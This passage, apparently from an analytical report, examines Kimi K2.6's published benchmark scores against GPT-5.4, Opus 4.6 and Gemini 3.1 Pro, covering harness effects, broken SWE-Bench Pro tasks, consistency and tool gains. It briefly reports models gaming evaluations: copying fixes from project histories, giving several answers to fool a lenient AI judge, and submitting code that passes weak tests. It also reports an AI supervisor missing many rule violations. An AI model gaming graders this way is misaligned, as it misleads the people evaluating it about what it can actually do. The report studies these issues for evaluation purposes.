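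The harness is the best-supported explanation for the rest. GPT-5.4 beats Opus 4.6 by 7.2 points on the leaderboard but loses to it by 6.2 in tests by the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), although both testers used plain command-line harnesses and treated the two models alike. Harnesses also vary within the leaderboard, where the three closed models ran in mini-SWE-agent but many older models ran in SWE-agent.

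The 53.4 for Opus 4.6 may also be low. CAIS measured 56.7, which would cut K2.6's lead to 1.9 points, or 14 tasks. In Quesma's (2026) chart of the Pro scores that companies had reported by 6 April, the older Opus 4.5 is above Opus 4.6, at 55.4, when it runs in Claude Code. Two other Chinese models, Qwen 3.6 Plus and MiniMax M2.7, are about three points above Opus 4.6. It seems likelier that Anthropic's setup for Opus 4.6 was less favorable than the Chinese companies' setups than that three of them overtook Anthropic on this one test in the same few weeks. However, the leaderboard's score for Opus 4.6 is even lower, at 51.9, which is evidence against this explanation.

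Moonshot's SWE-Bench Pro score for K2.6 may be too high. Moonshot reports 50.7 for K2.5, but Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-Bench Pro 1.0 (test)* lists that model at 47.3 and 42.8 in two other harnesses. If K2.6's score dropped by as much, it would be between 50.7 and 55.2, about the same as Opus 4.6's. This wouldn't be unusual. The coding company Cognition reported in *An Early Preview of SWE-1.6 and Research Update* that it tried to reproduce OpenAI's 56.8 for GPT-5.3-Codex in three harnesses and got 54.0 at best.

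If a harness effect explains K2.6's lead on Pro, it must also explain why K2.6 doesn't lead on Verified and Multilingual. A good harness may help more on long jobs, where a model has more chances to run out of steps or lose track of its edits. Anthropic may also have tested Opus 4.6 on Pro separately, since its February launch report covered Verified and Multilingual but not Pro, and the Pro score came later.

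Leaked solutions could also explain why K2.6 leads Opus 4.6 on SWE-bench Pro but not on SWE-bench Verified. If Opus 4.6 has memorized more of Verified than K2.6 has, the Verified scores hide a real K2.6 advantage that shows up on Pro. OpenAI's memorization tests included Opus 4.5 but no Kimi model, so it isn't known whether Anthropic's or Moonshot's models have memorized more.

The other way is through the project histories left in Pro's task environments, which can contain the real fix. CAIS hid the histories from the models and blocked access to GitHub, and *Intern-S2-Preview* describes a similar precaution. Moonshot doesn't mention any such precaution in its footnotes. According to CAIS, the original SWE-agent leaves the history visible, so K2.6 could probably see it unless Moonshot changed that part. In the test described earlier, Opus 4.6 scored almost seven points lower with the history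 hidden. The same drop would put K2.6 at about 52. But K2.6 may never have looked at the history, and Opus 4.6 may have had the same access in Anthropic's test.

The last possible explanation is the mix of tasks. K2.6 might be better than Opus 4.6 at large changes and no better at small ones. DeepSWE, a benchmark from the data company Datacurve, also tests large changes, with human solutions averaging 668 lines. ChatAI's *DeepSWE Is a New Coding Agent Benchmark* reports 24% for K2.6, the same as the small GPT-5.4-mini, and 32% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cheaper model than Opus. If the explanation were right, we would expect K2.6 to beat Sonnet. However, DeepSWE gives short instructions while Pro gives detailed requirements, so K2.6 could still have an advantage at large jobs with detailed specifications.

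K2.6 and Opus 4.6 are probably about equal at this kind of work, and most of the five-point gap between them probably comes from how the two companies ran the test. K2.6's lead over GPT-5.4 is even less secure, because GPT-5.4 scored 59.1 on the leaderboard, which is higher than K2.6's 58.6. However, GPT-5.4 has had several published tries in these comparisons, and K2.6 has had only one.

Moonshot's table has one SWE-Bench comparison in which both models ran under the same conditions, K2.6 against Gemini 3.1 Pro on SWE-Bench Multilingual. Moonshot ran both models itself, and Gemini scored 76.9 to K2.6's 76.7, a difference of less than one task out of 300.

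### Programs written from scratch

The other three coding benchmarks in this group test writing code to solve set problems rather than repairing a large project. SciCode uses scientific problems, while OJBench and LiveCodeBench use problems from programming contests. Gemini is first on all three, with 58.9 on SciCode, 70.7 on OJBench and 91.7 on LiveCodeBench.

K2.6 and Opus 4.6 score within a point of each other on each benchmark, which is consistent with about equal programming ability. Gemini leads K2.6 by 10.1 points on OJBench and 6.7 on SciCode. Its lead is only 2.1 points on LiveCodeBench, where all three models score near 90 and have little room to differ.

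On SWE-Bench Pro, however, K2.6 beats Gemini by 4.4 points using Google's score for Gemini and by 12.5 using the leaderboard's. Gemini seems to be better at working out a difficult algorithm than at finding its way around someone else's code. SWE-Bench Pro is more relevant to a company that mostly maintains existing software, while the contest problems are more relevant to a researcher who writes short programs for calculations.

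### Faulty tasks in SWE-Bench Pro

OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of Pro less than five months after making it. In a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, it estimated that about 30% of the public tasks are broken and stopped recommending the benchmark. Hyrax (2026) covered the audit on 9 July. Moonshot's choice of Pro was reasonable at the time, because OpenAI still recommended it when K2.6 was released in April.

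An automatic filter first picked out 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents then investigated each one, and a researcher made the final judgment, confirming 200 as broken. Five engineers also reviewed each of the 286 and judged 249 to be broken. Some tests require details that are missing from the task description, and some instructions omit or contradict what the tests check. These faults make tasks harder than they should be. Other tests check too little, so an incomplete solution passes. The engineers named this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, more than twice as often as the agents did.

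*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a post on the forum LessWrong, appeared the day after OpenAI first recommended Pro. Its author used Claude to check 100 random tasks and found that overly lenient tests were the most common fault. One task is to let users register without an email address, but both of its tests supply one. In another, the original programmers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the tests only pass code that repeats the mistake, so a model that correctly follows the instructions fails.

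Datacurve measured how often the tests misgrade solutions. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that it ran ten model configurations three times on each of 30 random Pro tasks and had a language model judge every solution. The tests had accepted 8.5% of the solutions judged wrong and rejected 24% of those judged correct. Datacurve was promoting its own benchmark, and 30 tasks is a small sample, but the results are broadly consistent with the other audits.

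Errors at those rates would change a score in a predictable way. If a model truly solves a share t of the tasks, its expected score is

score = 0.76t + 0.085(1 − t)

K2.6's score of 58.6 would then mean that it really solved about 74% of the tasks, and Opus 4.6's 53.4 would mean about 67%. Grading errors that affect every model equally make the gap between two models look smaller than it is, so they can't explain K2.6's lead.

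The errors may not affect every model equally, though. A test that requires a function name the task doesn't mention favors models that happen to choose names as the original programmers did, or that have seen their code. About 220 tasks are broken and K2.6 beat GPT-5.4 by about seven, so this could easily determine which of the two scores higher.

Artificial Analysis dropped SWE-Bench Pro from its rankings even before OpenAI's audit because some models were copying solutions from the project histories, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*.

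### Would the maintainers accept the change?

A solution can also pass a sound test and still be bad code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) applied stronger tests to 11,041 solutions to Verified tasks from the 30 highest-ranked systems, all of which the original tests had accepted. The stronger tests rejected 19.78% of these solutions. One Django task requires the software to convert a password to text before passing it on. The original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 solutions that skipped the conversion passed. Under the stronger tests, the top system's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2, and it dropped to fifth place. The 0.6-point gap between K2.6 and Opus 4.6 on Verified is therefore no reason to prefer either model, since better tests can change the ranking that much.

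In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four people who maintain three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 changes written by AI models and 47 by human programmers, without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. The projects had accepted all 47 human changes years before, but the maintainers accepted only 68% of them in this review, so METR scaled the models' results to that level.

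Even after this adjustment, the share of tasks with an acceptable solution was about 24 percentage points lower than the share that passed the tests. About half the passing changes would have needed more work. Some had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some broke other code, and some didn't fix the problem at all.

METR's results are also relevant to OpenAI's complaint that Verified's tests reject correct work. Maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found a valid change for only one of the issues. Both findings can be right, because OpenAI picked the tasks that were hardest for its model, while METR's tasks came from three projects. A faulty test also doesn't affect the result when the model's solution is wrong anyway.

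If K2.6 lost the same 24 points, its SWE-bench Verified score would fall from 80.2 to about 56. This is only a rough estimate, because METR tested no Kimi model and nothing newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The models also had just one attempt, while a human programmer would normally get feedback and revise. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the style problems.

The gap varied by model. GPT-5's changes had clearly worse code quality than those from Anthropic's models, a difference that the test scores don't reflect. K2.6's code quality could be like either's, and a company that plans to use it on its own software can find out by having its engineers review just a few dozen of K2.6's changes without knowing which model wrote them.

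## Working across applications and tools

Office jobs tend to involve several programs, while the coding tests each stay within a single project. For example, a request might arrive by email, with the figures in a spreadsheet and the result going into a database. Five benchmarks in Moonshot's table test this sort of work. K2.6 places second or third on four of them and last on APEX-Agents, which uses tasks from banking, consulting and law.

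### What the tests ask

Li and colleagues, a team led from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, built Toolathlon from 108 tasks in 32 applications, including Google Calendar, the note-taking service Notion and the online database Snowflake. The model uses most of these applications through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard that Anthropic introduced in 2024 for connecting models to other software. The instructions are short and deliberately vague. In one task, a user asks the model to update a table of job candidates without specifying a format, so the model has to infer it from the existing entries.

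*MCPMark* (Wu, Liu et al., 2025) uses the same protocol but only five services: Notion, GitHub, a database, a web browser and a folder of files. The project, led from the National University of Singapore, has 127 tasks. Their instructions average 289 words, so they leave less unspecified. One task is to collect contact details from a set of files and write them into a table.

*Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes 300 tasks for an automated assistant. Its overall score leaves out the 101 that involve images, video or visual design. Of the remaining 199, 161 are jobs such as scheduling or combining data from several services. In the other 38, the model advises a simulated client who reveals key facts only when asked.

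*APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) introduces 480 tasks set in 33 simulated projects. The paper is from Mercor, a company that recruits experts to help test and train AI. Teams of experienced bankers, consultants and lawyers spent five to ten days on each project and produced the files that the model has to search, an average of 166 per project. One of the shorter tasks is to calculate a company's price-to-earnings ratio from the share price in one file and the earnings in another. Experts needed an average of 1.4 hours per task in a sample of 96 tasks.

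In OSWorld-Verified, the model sees screenshots of a desktop and responds with mouse and keyboard actions, as a person would, without special connections to the software. The original OSWorld, from 2024, has 369 tasks. Before releasing the Verified version, XLANG, the research group that made OSWorld, had about ten people spend two months on more than 300 pieces of feedback.

An asterisk again marks a score that Moonshot measured itself for another company's model.

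| Test | Tasks | How success is checked | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toolathlon | 108 | Script inspects the final state | 50.0 | **54.6** | 47.2 | 48.8 |
| MCPMark | 127 | Script inspects the final state | 55.9 | **62.5**\* | 56.7\* | 55.9\* |
| Claw Eval (pass^3) | 199 | Fixed rules and an AI judge | 62.3 | 60.3 | **70.4** | 57.8 |
| Claw Eval (pass@3) | 199 | The same | 80.9 | 78.4 | 82.4 | **82.9** |
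| APEX-Agents | 452 in K2.6's test | AI judge, every criterion required | 27.9 | **33.3** | 33.0 | 32.0 |
| OSWorld-Verified | 369 | Script inspects the final state | 73.1 | **75.0** | 72.7 | – |

### One Toolathlon task, from inbox to grade book

In one task that Li and colleagues reproduce, a teacher wants the model to grade homework that students have emailed. The model must run each attached Python program and enter a score in Canvas, a course management system, giving 10 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. If a student has sent several versions, only the latest counts.

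Before the model starts, a setup script fills a mailbox and a Canvas course with realistic data. The harness then loads only the connections the task needs, which still give the model about 70 tools on a typical task.

A successful run would go roughly like this. The model opens one file with the homework requirements and another with student ID numbers. It searches the mailbox, downloads the attachments and compares the dates of repeated submissions. It runs each student's latest program in a terminal and checks the result against the requirements. Then it looks up the student's ID, enters the grade in Canvas and reports that it has finished.

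A script then compares the final state of the software with the correct one, which here presumably means the grades in Canvas. The model's own account of its work doesn't count. If it graded one student's earlier submission by mistake, it could fail the whole task even if every other grade were right. It could also fail by accepting a program that runs without an error but doesn't do what the homework asked.

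Li and colleagues suggest that models may struggle partly because they stop before looking at everything they need. Most models also did worse after a tool returned a very long output, such as the full contents of a database. More reasoning did not improve GPT-5's score, which was 30.6 at default effort and 29.0 at high effort. The maximum settings that Moonshot lists for the closed models may therefore be less of an advantage here than in mathematics.

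### Small gaps, mostly behind GPT-5.4

GPT-5.4 leads K2.6 by five tasks on Toolathlon and by about eight on MCPMark. Both benchmarks are so small that chance could explain either gap.

MCPMark is a better comparison than Toolathlon because Moonshot ran all four models itself. K2.6 ties with Gemini on MCPMark and trails Opus 4.6 by one task. On Toolathlon, the closed models' scores match the March leaderboard from the benchmark's makers, Li and colleagues, which lists Opus 4.6 in a different harness (Anthropic's Claude Agent SDK) from the other two. The harness difference alone could account for K2.6's three-task lead over Opus. K2.6 also leads Gemini by 1.2 points, but Gemini's score has a standard deviation of 2.3 points across runs.

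The leaderboard offers some support for the "Open-source SOTA" claim on K2.6's launch page, which couldn't be tested with Moonshot's own table. The leaderboard's best open-weight model in March was MiniMax M2.1, at 40.7. K2.6 is nine points higher, but with 108 tasks that gap is less than two standard errors.

GPT-5.4, K2.6 and Opus 4.6 score within 2.3 points of each other on OSWorld-Verified. Their order means very little, because OpenAI raised an earlier model's score on this test by four times that much just by keeping screenshots at their original resolution, and Moonshot doesn't describe K2.6's setup in its footnotes. All three models beat the 72.4% that OpenAI gives for human performance, but that figure comes from the original 2024 benchmark, before XLANG repaired it.

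However, GPT-5.4 leads K2.6 on four of the five benchmarks, though the gaps are small. Dividing each gap by its standard error and combining all five, with pass^3 for Claw Eval, puts GPT-5.4 ahead by about 1.6 standard errors, or 2.4 by Wang's rule for paired comparisons. GPT-5.4 is probably somewhat better than K2.6 at operating software, but different harnesses could explain part of the gap.

### Solving a task once or every time

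Moonshot reports K2.6's consistency on only one of the five benchmarks, Claw Eval. The model solved 80.9% of the tasks at least once in three attempts (pass@3) and 62.3% in all three (pass^3).

Suppose K2.6 had the same chance of success, p, on every task. Its pass^3 would then be p³, and a pass^3 of 62.3% would require p to be 0.854. The chance of at least one success in three attempts would be

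pass@3 = 1 − (1 − 0.854)³ = 0.997

or 99.7%, far above the real 80.9. The tasks must therefore differ greatly in difficulty for K2.6, which solves some of them reliably and others almost never. The published percentages convert into these numbers of tasks:

| Model | All three attempts succeed | One or two succeed | None succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 124 | 37 | 38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 120 | 36 | 43 |
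| Claude Opus 4.6 | 140 | 24 | 35 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 115 | 50 | 34 |

With equal chances on every task, K2.6 would have failed all three attempts on fewer than one task. It did so on 38.

K2.6 solved nearly as many tasks at least once as Opus 4.6 (161 versus 164), but it was less consistent. K2.6 solved 77% of its 161 tasks all three times, while Opus solved 85% of its 164. Gemini solved the most tasks at least once but was the least consistent, at 70%.

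Someone who leaves an assistant to work unattended gets one attempt and may not notice a failure until later. A single attempt by K2.6 would succeed between 69% and 75% of the time, depending on how many of the 37 mixed tasks it solved twice. The range for Opus is 74% to 78%. Trying again helps with the mixed tasks, but only if a person or a program can tell that the first attempt failed. A retry will rarely help with the 38 tasks that K2.6 never solved.

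A company could sort its own recurring jobs in the same way, by running each one several times before automating it. Three successes are weak evidence of reliability, because a job that succeeds 90% of the time has a 73% chance of passing three trials in a row but only a 4% chance of completing 30 nightly runs without a failure.

Real services also go down, so Ye and colleagues made service calls fail or stall at random. As the failure rate rose from zero to 60%, pass@3 hardly changed, but pass^3 fell by up to 24 points. Opus 4.6 was the most resilient of the three models in the main test. K2.6 wasn't included, and the published scores for the closed models come from runs without these failures, so all the figures above probably overstate how well the models perform in everyday use.

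An unattended assistant can also take actions it shouldn't. The benchmark has 86 tasks that forbid certain actions, and a single violation reduces the score for that attempt to zero. Ye and colleagues detect violations by checking the logs against fixed rules. A language model given the full transcript and the grading code missed 12 of 27 violations. A company that uses a second model to supervise K2.6 should therefore add fixed rules as well.

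### A much lower score for Kimi K2.5

The closed models' Claw Eval scores in Moonshot's table match, to the decimal, those published by the benchmark's makers, Ye and colleagues, so Moonshot almost certainly copied them. Moonshot ran K2.6 itself. Both groups have published scores for the older K2.5, so their setups can be compared.

| Kimi K2.5 on Claw Eval | pass@3 | pass^3 |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 75.4 | 52.3 |
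| Ye and colleagues | 68.8 | 37.2 |

The pass^3 gap of 15.1 points amounts to 30 tasks, which is too many to be explained by chance. If K2.6's score dropped by as much under the makers' setup, its pass^3 would be about 47, and it would fall from second place to last.

The makers' score for K2.5 may not be the fairer one. They set the temperature to zero for every model, while Moonshot used its recommended 1.0 for K2.6 unless it noted otherwise. According to the footnotes in its release post, Moonshot used version 1.1 of the benchmark, and the tasks may have changed between versions. K2.6's four-task lead over GPT-5.4 on pass^3 is too small to rely on when setups differ this much. Opus 4.6's lead over K2.6 is more reliable, because K2.6 trails it even in Moonshot's own test.

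### Last place on professional work

K2.6 came last on APEX-Agents, solving about 24 fewer tasks than GPT-5.4. By Wang's rule, it trails GPT-5.4 by 2.6 standard errors, Opus 4.6 by 2.4 and Gemini by 1.9, so its last place is unlikely to be due to chance.

All four models failed at least two-thirds of the tasks. To pass, an answer has to meet every criterion the experts wrote for that task, four on average. In the original study, Gemini 3 Flash met an average of 39.5% of the criteria per task but met all of them on only 24.0% of the tasks. This strict grading lowers every model's score, but it doesn't explain why K2.6 scored lowest.

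Earlier Kimi models tended to get stuck in loops, which would lower their scores here. Vidgen and colleagues stopped any APEX-Agents attempt that exceeded 250 steps, by which point a model was usually repeating itself. Kimi K2 Thinking reached the limit in 29.8% of its attempts, while no closed model did so in more than 3.2%. On MCPMark, Wu and colleagues saw the first Kimi K2 make more and more tool calls with declining success. K2.6 scores seven times K2 Thinking's 4.0 on APEX-Agents, so it has probably overcome most of this problem, but occasional loops could still account for some of a five-point gap.

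*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, 2026) reports that Kimi K3, a later model, searched the project's emails and messages in only about 15% of its attempts, although the instructions included a note that these could contain useful details. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched them in 93%. When K3 did search, its success rate improved more than any other model's. K2.6 may have had the same weakness, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol searched just as rarely as K3, so the problem isn't specific to Kimi.

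K2.6's smaller context window could also hurt it in projects with so many files. Mercor's harness summarizes earlier work once the window is 70% full. K2.6 reaches that point at about 184,000 tokens, while a model with a million-token window reaches it at 700,000. This would matter only on the longest tasks, and only if Moonshot used a similar harness.

The last possible explanation is that K2.6 was worse at exploiting the grader. In July 2026, Mercor found that models were raising their scores by giving several answers to questions with one right answer, because the AI judge checked only whether the right answer appeared somewhere. With a stricter judge, some older models' scores fell by more than 20% or 20 points (Bennett and colleagues don't specify which). If the closed models gave several answers more often than K2.6 did in April, the old judge caused part of K2.6's deficit, but K2.6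 may equally have done so more often than they did.

Moonshot published only a total for K2.6, so outsiders can't tell which of these explanations is right. A breakdown by profession, or just the share of attempts that ran out of steps, would narrow them down.

### Mercor's own leaderboard

The GPT-5.4 announcement includes a testimonial, apparently from Mercor, that puts the model at the top of the APEX-Agents leaderboard. GPT-5.4 also ranks first in Moonshot's table, but the scores there may not come from that leaderboard. The most likely source for the closed models' scores is Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, because Moonshot followed that version of the test in leaving out two investment-banking projects.

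Using scores from other setups can change the ranking. The comparison site LLM Stats lists a self-reported 33.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is 1.5 points higher than in Moonshot's table and would put it first. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which tests different ways of giving models access to software, says its APEX-Agents scores aren't directly comparable with the public leaderboard's because the leaderboard uses maximum reasoning effort and newer versions of the tools.

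K2.6's 27.9 shouldn't be compared with scores on the current leaderboard, because Mercor has since changed the test. Version 1.1, from September 2026, has 240 tasks with clearer specifications and the stricter judge. Mercor lists Gemini 4 Argon first with 82.4%, and the rest of the top five are also newer than the models in Moonshot's table. Claude Opus 5 had led the old version with 43.5%, according to Mercor's *Opus 5 tops the APEX-Agents leaderboard*. The increase comes partly from better models and partly from the clearer tasks.

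The original study from January 2026 is a fairer reference point. The best of the eight models it tested scored 24.0. K2.6 beat that score three months later, on slightly fewer tasks, but by then OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had all released models that scored above 30.

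## Reasoning and vision, with and without tools

K2.6 does worst without tools. It comes last on four of the five no-tool reasoning tests in Moonshot's table, and on the fifth, IMO-AnswerBench, it beats only Opus 4.6.

K2.6 moves from last place to first on Humanity's Last Exam when the models can use search and code. It may be unusually good at using tools, but other explanations could also account for the change. Most of the vision tests have scores with and without Python, which help to distinguish between these explanations.

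### Five tests without tools

On Humanity's Last Exam without tools, K2.6 answers 34.7% of the questions correctly, compared with 39.8% for GPT-5.4, 40.0% for Opus 4.6 and 44.4% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. It trails Gemini by about 240 questions and the other two by about 130, which is too many to be due to chance. This comparison is one of the fairest in the table, because the harness matters little when a model has no tools. Moonshot's limit of 98,304 generated tokens per question could still have affected K2.6's score.

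GPQA-Diamond has 198 multiple-choice science questions that both experts who tried them got right and most non-experts got wrong. K2.6 scores 90.5, Opus 4.6 91.3, GPT-5.4 92.8 and Gemini 94.3. That means K2.6 gets about 19 questions wrong, Opus 17, GPT-5.4 14 and Gemini 11.

The other three tests cover mathematics. AIME is an American exam for high-school students who did well in an earlier contest. Each exam has 15 problems, and the median student solves four to six. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999. HMMT is a harder student competition, and IMO-AnswerBench has olympiad problems with short answers.

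K2.6 scores 96.4 on AIME 2026, and the closed models score between 96.7 and 99.2. The year's two papers have 30 problems in total, so one problem is worth 3.3 points, which is more than the gap between the highest and lowest scores. K2.6 and Opus each miss about one problem per attempt at the full set, Gemini about one every two attempts, and GPT-5.4 about one every four.

Models with scores this close to 100 are hard to rank. A model with a 97% chance of solving each of 30 problems gets a perfect score 40% of the time, and a model with a 99% chance does so 74% of the time. Repeating the test reduces the effect of luck, but the ranking then depends on the one or two problems that some models still don't reliably solve.

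The testing company Vals AI has stopped running AIME on new models for this reason. Vals AI's *AIME* shows the last ranking, from 16 April 2026, based on eight runs of 60 problems from 2024 and 2025. Twelve models score between 95.4 and 98.1. Kimi K2.5 ties with Opus 4.6 at 95.6, just behind GPT-5.4 at 96.7. The models differ much more in how much they write. GPT-5.4 used about 9,300 tokens per problem, while K2.5 used 21,500 and Opus 23,000.

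Old exam papers also leak into training data. Anthropic measured 99.8 for Opus 4.6 on AIME 2025 but was concerned that leaked answers had inflated the score. On AIME 2026, Opus scores 96.7 in Moonshot's table.

GPQA-Diamond is also nearly saturated. Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview all score between 94.2 and 94.6, a difference of less than one question. Yet in the comparison that Digital Applied copied from Anthropic's Opus 4.7 release, Mythos Preview beats Opus 4.7 by 13.5 points on SWE-Bench Pro. GPQA-Diamond scores can suggest that K2.6 is somewhat behind the best models, but they no longer show how far behind it is.

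Z.ai's models show the same effect over time. From GLM-5.1 to GLM-5.2, the AIME 2026 score rose by only 3.9 points, to 99.2, while the Humanity's Last Exam score rose by 9.5 and the HMMT score by 9.9, according to AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.2*, a repost of Z.ai's results. The 5-to-10-point gaps on Humanity's Last Exam are therefore better evidence of K2.6's weakness than its last places on AIME and GPQA-Diamond.

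### Conflicting mathematics scores

The mathematics scores also depend on who reports them. Moonshot took two IMO-AnswerBench scores from Z.ai's post about GLM-5.1. Z.ai's results, reposted in AlphaNeural's *GLM 5.1*, include the same closed models on AIME and HMMT, but Moonshot reports different scores for those tests.

| Test | Reported by | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
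|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2026 | Moonshot | 96.4 | 99.2 | 96.7 | 98.3 |
| AIME 2026 | Z.ai | – | 98.7 | 95.6 | 98.2 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Moonshot | 92.7 | 97.7 | 96.2 | 94.7 |
| HMMT, February 2026 | Z.ai | – | 91.8 | 84.3 | 87.3 |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Moonshot | 86.0 | 91.4 | 75.3 | 91.0\* |
| IMO-AnswerBench | Z.ai | – | 91.4 | 75.3 | 81.0 |

K2.6's HMMT score of 92.7 would come first in Z.ai's table, but the comparison would be unfair because K2.5 scores 5.8 points lower there than in Moonshot's table. The same drop would put K2.6 at about 87, level with Gemini, ahead of Opus and behind GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 comes first in both companies' tables, but the order of the other three is uncertain.

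On IMO-AnswerBench, Moonshot ran Gemini itself and got a score ten points higher than Z.ai's. If it had copied the whole row from Z.ai, K2.6 would have come second. Moonshot's choices on both tests made its own model look worse, which is some evidence against deliberate cherry-picking.

The same ten-point difference makes me doubt Opus 4.6's IMO-AnswerBench score of 75.3, which comes from Z.ai's table. Opus 4.5, an older model, scored 78.5 in Moonshot's own test for the *Kimi K2.5* model card. IMO-AnswerBench is the only reasoning benchmark where K2.6 beats Opus 4.6, and the lead might be much smaller if one tester had run both models.

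### Why K2.6 gains so much on Humanity's Last Exam

All four models score higher on Humanity's Last Exam with tools, and K2.6 gains the most. The table also shows each gain as a share of the questions the model missed without tools, since a model that misses more has more room to improve.

| Model | No tools | With tools | Gain from tools | Gain as a share of missed questions | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
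| Kimi K2.6 | 34.7 | 54.0 | 19.3 | 30% | Search, browser, code |
| GPT-5.4 | 39.8 | 52.1 | 12.3 | 20% | Not specified |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 40.0 | 53.0 | 13.0 | 22% | Search, page fetching, code |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 44.4 | 51.4 | 7.0 | 13% | Search, code |

K2.6's gain is 6.3 points larger than Opus's, a difference of about three standard errors, so it is probably not due to chance. K2.6 also gains 19.1 points on the text-only questions, from 36.4 to 55.5, so its gain isn't limited to questions with images.

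K2.6 may have less knowledge stored in its parameters and make up for it by looking things up. The exam has many questions about obscure facts, and search gives every model access to much the same information. The scores fit this explanation well, since the four models are spread over 9.7 points without tools and only 2.6 with them. Other Chinese models also score low without tools and catch up when they can use them. In Z.ai's table, GLM-5.1 rises from 31.0 to 52.3 and Qwen3.6-Plus from 28.8 to 50.6.

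However, a low score without tools doesn't always mean a large gain with them. GPT-5.2, an older OpenAI model, scored 34.5 without tools, almost the same as K2.6, but only 45.5 with them.

The gains are also similar across each company's models. GPT-5.2 gained 11.0 points and GPT-5.4 12.3. Gemini 3 Pro gained 8.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 7.0, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026). K2.5 gained 20.1, close to K2.6's 19.3. Companies differ in how they train their models and how they set up their tests, and either difference could produce this pattern.

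The setup is probably a large part of why Gemini's gain is small. Google DeepMind lists only search and code as Gemini's tools on this exam, but lists search, Python and browsing on BrowseComp, where Gemini beats the other three. A model that can't open the pages it finds has to rely on short excerpts. Google also blocked sites that might contain the answers. Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026), about a related model, gives Hugging Face as an example.

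Leaked answers could account for part of K2.6's gain if Moonshot didn't block sites that host them, such as Hugging Face. K2 Thinking, the earlier Kimi model, scored 6.4 points higher with access to Hugging Face. Subtracting 6.4 points from K2.6's gain leaves 12.9, close to Opus's 13.0. But Moonshot probably still blocked the site when it tested K2.6, so subtracting the full 6.4 points probably overcorrects.

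K2.6's token limit for reasoning also rose from 98,304 to 262,144 when it had tools, according to the footnotes in Moonshot's release post. Extra computation seems to help on this exam. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro scored 42.7 without tools and 58.7 with them, a gain of 16.0 points, compared with 12.3 for the ordinary GPT-5.4.

K2.6's gain from tools seems more likely to come from a combination of less stored knowledge and a favorable setup than from better tool use alone. If it were simply better at using tools, we would expect it to also lead on BrowseComp and Toolathlon, which depend on them, but it comes third and second. The gain also depends heavily on the harness. In the Japanese finance test described earlier, tools raised K2.6's score by 15.6 points in one harness and lowered it by 15.2 in another.

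The difference matters to companies that want an open-weight model so they can run it on their own servers. If they cut those servers off from the internet to protect their data, K2.6 can't search the web. Its score without tools then better predicts how it will handle specialist questions, unless the company gives it a good library of internal documents.

### Reading a chart with Python

In the vision tests, the tool is Python, which K2.6 can use to edit and measure images. Python helps partly because services often shrink large images before the model processes them, which can erase small details. OpenAI's "high" setting for GPT-5.4, for example, limits images to 2.56 million pixels in total and 2,048 pixels on any side.

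Suppose a model has to compare two bars in one chart on a page of charts, and the image is 4,000 by 3,000 pixels. OpenAI's "high" setting would shrink the image to about 1,850 by 1,390 pixels. A label 20 pixels tall would shrink to about nine, and the two bars might look equal.

With Python, the model can look at the whole page to find the right panel, then write code to crop that panel from the original file. The harness runs the code and returns the crop as a new image. The crop is small enough that it doesn't have to be shrunk, so the labels are readable again. The model can also enlarge it.

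Next, the model measures the bars. Suppose it finds the axis mark for 0 at pixel row 620 and the mark for 50 at row 120, counting from the top. Its code looks for the rows where the color changes and finds the tops of the bars at rows 290 and 310. If the axis is evenly spaced, the value of the first bar is

50 × (620 − 290) / (620 − 120) = 33

The same calculation gives 31 for the second bar, so the first is taller by 2.

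Python makes the measurement precise, but the model still has to choose what to measure. If it cropped the wrong panel or treated a logarithmic axis as linear, its answer would be wrong despite the precise measurement.

A cropping tool alone can raise a model's vision score a lot. Anthropic gave Opus 4.6 a simple one on FigQA, a set of questions about figures in biology papers, and its score rose from 58.0 to 78.3, just above the human expert score of 77. The same tool raised Opus 4.5 from 56.6 to 69.4. Opus 4.6 leads Opus 4.5 by 8.9 points with the tool but only 1.4 without it, so most of its progress on this test came from making better use of the crops.

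### Scores with and without Python

Moonshot reports five vision benchmarks:

- MMMU-Pro has college-level questions from many subjects. Its makers removed questions that a model could answer without the picture and raised the number of answer choices from four to ten. In one version, the question itself is part of the image.
- CharXiv tests multi-step reasoning about charts from research papers in eight scientific fields. Anthropic used 1,000 questions.
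- MathVision has mathematics problems with figures.
- BabyVision has basic visual puzzles that need little specialist knowledge.
- V\* asks about small details in large images.

The table shows each model's score without Python, its score with Python and the gain in brackets. Asterisks again mark scores from Moonshot's own tests of the closed models.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2.6 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
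|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 79.4 → 80.1 (+0.7) | 81.2 → 82.1 (+0.9) | 73.9 → 77.3 (+3.4) | 83.0\* → 85.3\* (+2.3) |
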